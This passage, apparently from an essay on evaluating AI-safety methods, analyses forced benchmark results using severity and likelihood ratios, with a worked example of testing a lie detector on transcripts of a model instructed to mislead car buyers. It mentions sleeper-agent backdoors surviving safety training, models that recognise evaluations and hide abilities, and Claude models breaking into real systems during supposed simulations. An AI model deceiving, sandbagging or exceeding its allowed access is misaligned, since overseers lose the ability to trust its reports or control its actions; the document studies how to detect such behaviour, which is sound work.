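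| Simulated causal data | Variance grows from cause to effect | Algorithms that exploit variance | Success | Rescaling the variables |
| Planted behaviours | Narrow training leaves traces | Methods that compare a model with its original | Success | Planting the same behaviour in several ways |
| Withheld information | The judge cannot read the story | Judges without help | Failure | Debates in which the judge sees everything |
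| Deception labels | The label comes from an instruction to lie | Detectors of such instructions | Success | Role-play that deceives nobody |

Most of these results are only nearly guaranteed. More of them are forced successes than forced failures, and some of the failures make a competing method look better. For example, debate looks valuable when compared with a judge who can't read the story, and almost any alternative looks impressive next to ordinary training's 10% accuracy on Colored MNIST.

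Each check in the last column added a condition under which sound and unsound methods should score differently, rather than more items of the same kind.

### Four ways to force a result

Sometimes the method never receives the information that determines the right answer. Examples are the judge without the story, the auditor who has to guess a random trigger, and any classifier whose training pictures show every cow on grass. The designer has to supply the missing information or compare only methods with equal access to it.

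When a benchmark's questions have been filtered, the model may have everything it needs to answer them, but the designers chose them after seeing its answers. Testing the model on a random sample of the questions from before the filtering avoids this selection.

Explanations of untrained networks score well because the criterion rules out very little, as also happens when alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex. In such cases the criterion needs to be stricter, and a negative control shows whether it is strict enough.

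In the remaining cases, the test shares an assumption with the method. The simulated causal data contained the variance pattern that some algorithms exploit, and narrow training left traces in the model organisms that some auditing tools detect. The method may be very good at detecting what the test's designers put in, so the remedy is to test it on data made in a different way.

Several cases fit two of these descriptions. A gradient attack on a rounded image lacks the information it needs, but it is also true that every defence with a hidden gradient meets the criterion "survives this attack". On Colored MNIST, ordinary training discards the record of which domain each picture came from, and with it the hint about colour. On splits where the misleading cue still works, the test and ordinary training also both rely on old cues continuing to work. Deception tests can combine a shared assumption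 with selection, as when Cooney's team kept only replies whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A new way of eliciting lies would leave that selection in place, so such a test needs both remedies.

### Severe tests, empty experiments and discriminative validity

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim's flaws, had there been any. Mayo calls such a test severe. For a simple pass–fail test, the severity of a pass is

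severity = 1 − P(pass | claim false)

The dowsing contest has a severity of zero. Mayo also requires the result to fit the claim. This excludes a contest that passes 5% of entrants at random, because a pass is equally improbable whether the claim is true or false.

Severity is close to the likelihood ratio, but it is a property of the whole procedure, including any choices the researchers made after seeing the data. The best of the 1,000 random directions for detecting sleeper agents had an AUROC of 0.953. If someone published only that direction, the score would look very unlikely to be luck, even though a search over 1,000 random directions was expected to produce a score like that. The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion if "the result" means whatever the whole search would have reported, but it is easy to make the mistake of calculating the ratio for the best direction alone.

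Mayo also objects to comparing likelihoods because you can always invent a rival claim that fits the data perfectly. You can calculate how to revise your odds from the likelihood ratio, but not from severity.

The psychologist Jan Smedslund worried about "pseudo-empirical" research, which uses experiments to study claims that are logically necessary. *What is psychologic?* (1990) describes his system, which sets out the psychology implicit in everyday language as definitions, axioms and theorems. The system is meant to show which relationships follow from the meanings of words and which only observation can settle. Suppose a psychologist recruits 200 people to find out whether unexpected events surprise them. Every competent speaker agrees that they do, and denying it hardly makes sense, so the experiment can only confirm what the words already mean.

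For a claim like this, the likelihood ratio is undefined rather than 1, because its denominator is the probability of the result if the claim were false, and the claim can't be false. Most of the eight cases are different. An image defence, for example, may or may not be robust, but the test can't distinguish the two. A few results come close to what Smedslund complained about. If a dataset's designers kept only the photographs that a network got wrong, measuring that network's accuracy on the set adds no information. Neither does testing a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE, since a theorem guarantees that the probe will perform at chance.

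*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a test of "discriminative validity", which concerns how a system achieves its score. A benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can satisfy it, or if it can't single out a system that has the mechanism. The evaluator specifies the claimed capability, identifies the theory behind it, and derives what a system would need according to that theory. The evaluator then checks whether the benchmark could distinguish such a system from an imitation.

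Kalaitzidis examines a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously from their surroundings. They suggest measuring how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. A system could do well on either measure without the learning process that the proposal's sources describe. One of those sources, cybernetics, treats learning as the correction of errors through feedback from the environment. Kalaitzidis would therefore cut the feedback partway through and see whether learning suffers, because if it doesn't, the system wasn't using that feedback to get its score.

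This suits claims about mechanism, such as "the network implements this algorithm". It suits robustness less well, because a defence that keeps classifying attacked images correctly is robust however it works. The definition is also all-or-nothing, whereas severity and the likelihood ratio come in degrees. Kalaitzidis says the framework should be rejected if its criteria predict behaviour in new conditions no better than ordinary benchmarks do. Nobody has run that comparison, and so far the framework has one worked audit.

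### The procedure on an invented benchmark

The checks from the eight cases combine into a procedure:

1. Write down what a useless method and a perfect method would each score.
2. Run negative and positive controls.
3. Run a trivial baseline with the same access as the method.
4. Change how you built the benchmark and test again.
5. Report the forced part of the result separately.

Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts of a language model selling used cars. In 500 of them, the system prompt tells the model to mislead buyers about the car's faults, and it does. The other 500 are ordinary sales conversations with true answers. A detector passes if it classifies at least 90% of the transcripts correctly. A supplier's detector passes, and the supplier claims it detects lies.

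A perfect lie detector would score 100% and a coin 50%, which makes the benchmark look fine. But the coin is too weak a rival. A detector that recognises instructions to mislead, and knows nothing about lying, would also score 100%. Allow for some errors, and say that a lie detector and an instruction detector each pass with probability 0.95:

LR = 0.95 / 0.95 = 1

You can tell before collecting any transcripts that a pass would be no evidence of which of the two the supplier has built.

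As a negative control, the company adds 100 scenes in which the system prompt tells the model to play a crooked dealer for a user who is rehearsing a play. The user knows the dealer's lines are false, so a lie detector should not flag them. If the company adds these scenes to the total, an instruction detector that gets all 100 wrong and the other 1,000 cases right still scores 91% and passes. The company therefore has to apply the 90% pass mark to the scenes separately.

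A lie detector should still pass with a probability of about 0.95. Most instruction detectors will now fail, but some may react only to wordings that the scenes happen to lack, so say they pass with probability 0.10:

LR = 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

Someone who started at even odds between the two kinds of detector should now be about 90% confident that this one detects lies. With the instruction detector as the rival, the severity of a pass has risen from 0.05 to 0.90. A pass is now useful evidence, although the benchmark still fails Kalaitzidis's definition because an instruction detector can pass.

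The positive control requires lies that the model was not instructed to tell. In another 100 conversations, the model has been told it may accept £6,000 for a car, but it tells the buyer it can't go below £7,000. It has no instruction to mislead anyone, so an instruction detector has nothing to detect. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from the two controls would overstate the evidence, because both target the same rival explanation, and if one control fails to rule out a version of it, the other may well fail too.

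The next step is to compare the detector with a trivial baseline. If misleading answers tend to be longer, a rule that flags any answer over 75 words might get 88% right on the original transcripts, which would make the supplier's 92% much less impressive. The baseline needs the same access as the detector, because a detector that reads activations could beat a word counter just by detecting information from the system prompt. The baseline for that detector should be an equally simple probe, such as one that detects whether a sales script is present.

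Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, show why even a simple baseline is worth running. They checked five safety benchmarks by editing the questions and seeing whether the scores of two small language models changed when they should. One benchmark, BBQ, tests for social bias, so swapping the demographic groups in a question shouldn't change a fair model's answers. One of the models, Qwen, scored only 34.0% on the original three-option questions, where guessing gives 33.3%. The swaps had no effect on Qwen, but they would also have no effect on a model that always picked the first option, so the result doesn't show that Qwen is fair. Li and colleagues interpret such a result only if the model beats guessing by at least two standard errors, about 6.7 points here.

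The company could vary the construction by getting its model to lie in other ways, such as through a financial incentive or fine-tuning, and in other settings, such as job references. It would then test the detector on a kind of lie its developers had not used. If accuracy drops from 95% to 60%, the detector has mostly learned to recognize the used-car scripts.

If a variation never reaches the model, the score can't change and will look very robust. Li and colleagues relabelled the answer options on two benchmarks to see whether the labels mattered, but their scoring program built its own prompts without the new labels, so every edit left the model's input unchanged. An earlier check missed this because it compared prompts from a different part of the code, where only 0.2% and 1.8% of the edits had no effect.

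They then introduced another bug while fixing the first. The new scorer looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and fell back on the more common label, so rewording the questions had an effect of exactly zero. They found the bug only by looking at the raw probabilities, which are worth checking whenever an effect is exactly zero or an accuracy is exactly 100%.

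Finally, the company should report separate scores for the three parts of its benchmark, perhaps 95% on the original transcripts (where an instruction detector would do as well), 93% on the scenes and 71% on the uninstructed lies. A single average would mostly reflect the first figure. Li and colleagues are similarly careful with their headline result. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark earned the label "confirmatory", but two of the six checks the label required existed only as proposals, so they call the absence of confirmatory results "a procedural fact rather than an empirical verdict about benchmarks".

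### Would the methods have found a higher risk?

The same question arises for whole safety assessments. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

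A conclusion can be right even when the test behind it is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the methods would report low risk with probability 0.95 if the risk were low and 0.80 if it were high. The ratio is about 1.2, so the report's verdict should raise anyone's odds that the risk is low by only about 20%. Someone could still have other reasons to be confident that the risk is low, such as evidence that the models couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan.

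Anthropic lists ways its evidence could mislead. Models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A misaligned model that knows when it is being tested could behave well throughout and get the same clean record as an aligned one. Models may also have stronger covert capabilities than the company thinks. That possibility also weakens the argument from limited capabilities, since a model that hides its abilities would look limited.

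Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company with a veto can block harsh reviews, so the published ones may be selected by their outcome. This can't explain why the review contains criticism, but it makes the favourable part slightly weaker evidence, because a verdict of high risk might never have been published.

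A search of Anthropic's own records came closer to having a positive control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

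Finding the four known incidents makes the absence of others more convincing, but four is a small sample. If the search catches each incident independently with probability r, it catches all four with probability r⁴, which is 66% when r is 0.9 and 6% when r is 0.5. At 95% confidence, r could be as low as 0.47. All four incidents also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they may be weak evidence of how well the search finds other kinds of incident. And if the team had adjusted the search until it found these four, finding them would have been guaranteed. A stronger control would be to hide invented incidents of many kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search catches, much as Zimmermann's team planted adversarial examples in image classifiers.

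### When a guaranteed result is useful

Some claims need only one example. Every photograph in ImageNet-A shows that the filtering networks can fail on a clear picture, and researchers can study those failures without knowing how common they are. Mathematical existence proofs work the same way. Farquhar's team proved that every yes-or-no feature can satisfy the consistency loss, so a low loss doesn't prove that a probe has found the truth. In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers planted the hidden behaviour, but nothing forced it to survive safety training, so its survival was a real finding.

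Unit tests rely on guarantees too. *What is psychologic?* recommends testing a study's procedures by comparing its outcomes with what follows logically. Bachelors are unmarried by definition, so a survey finding that 4% of them are married points to a problem with the questionnaire. But the test must be able to fail. Li and colleagues ask for every repair to come with a unit test that fails on the targeted bug, because a test that also passes on the broken code can't show whether the repair worked.

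Impossibility theorems make some experiments unnecessary, such as comparing ten ways of guessing a random trigger. They can also expose a flaw in an experiment. Suppose two models produce identical distributions of text, yet a text-only detector tells them apart 70% of the time over thousands of answers. The theorem rules this out, so the detector must be using some other clue, such as the order of the files or a difference in formatting.

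### Doesn't every benchmark build in assumptions?

One could object that this standard is too strict, because every benchmark rests on assumptions. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only risks their designers defined in advance, and that only 72 state which risks they leave out.

An assumption usually narrows what a result is about without making the result worthless. A benchmark of toxic language leaves out deception, but its scores are still informative about toxic language, because a model that produces a lot of it will do badly. A good score is nearly uninformative as evidence that the model never deceives anyone, because a model that lies politely would get the same score. Whether a result is guaranteed therefore depends on the claim as well as the benchmark, and stating what a benchmark leaves out helps readers avoid the wrong claim.

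Mayo's point about invented rivals suggests a harder version of the objection. For any benchmark, you can imagine a detector that flags exactly the items labelled as lies and is useless on everything else. It passes with certainty, so against that rival no pass is ever evidence of lie detection. The way out is to weigh each rival by how plausible it is. The lower half of the likelihood ratio is then an average over the different ways in which the claim could be false:

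P(pass | claim false) = Σ P(rival | claim false) · P(pass | rival)

In the used-car example, suppose that if the supplier's detector doesn't detect lies, it has a 60% chance of detecting instructions and a 40% chance of being bad, in which case it passes with probability 0.05. On the original benchmark, the average probability of passing is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, which gives a ratio of 1.6. With the role-play scenes, the average falls to 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, and the ratio rises to about 12.

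These weights are judgements, and careful people may disagree about them. An instruction detector should get a large weight because instructions produced all the lies in the original data. A detector that has memorised the answers should get almost no weight if the company kept the transcripts private, but much more if it put them online a year ago.
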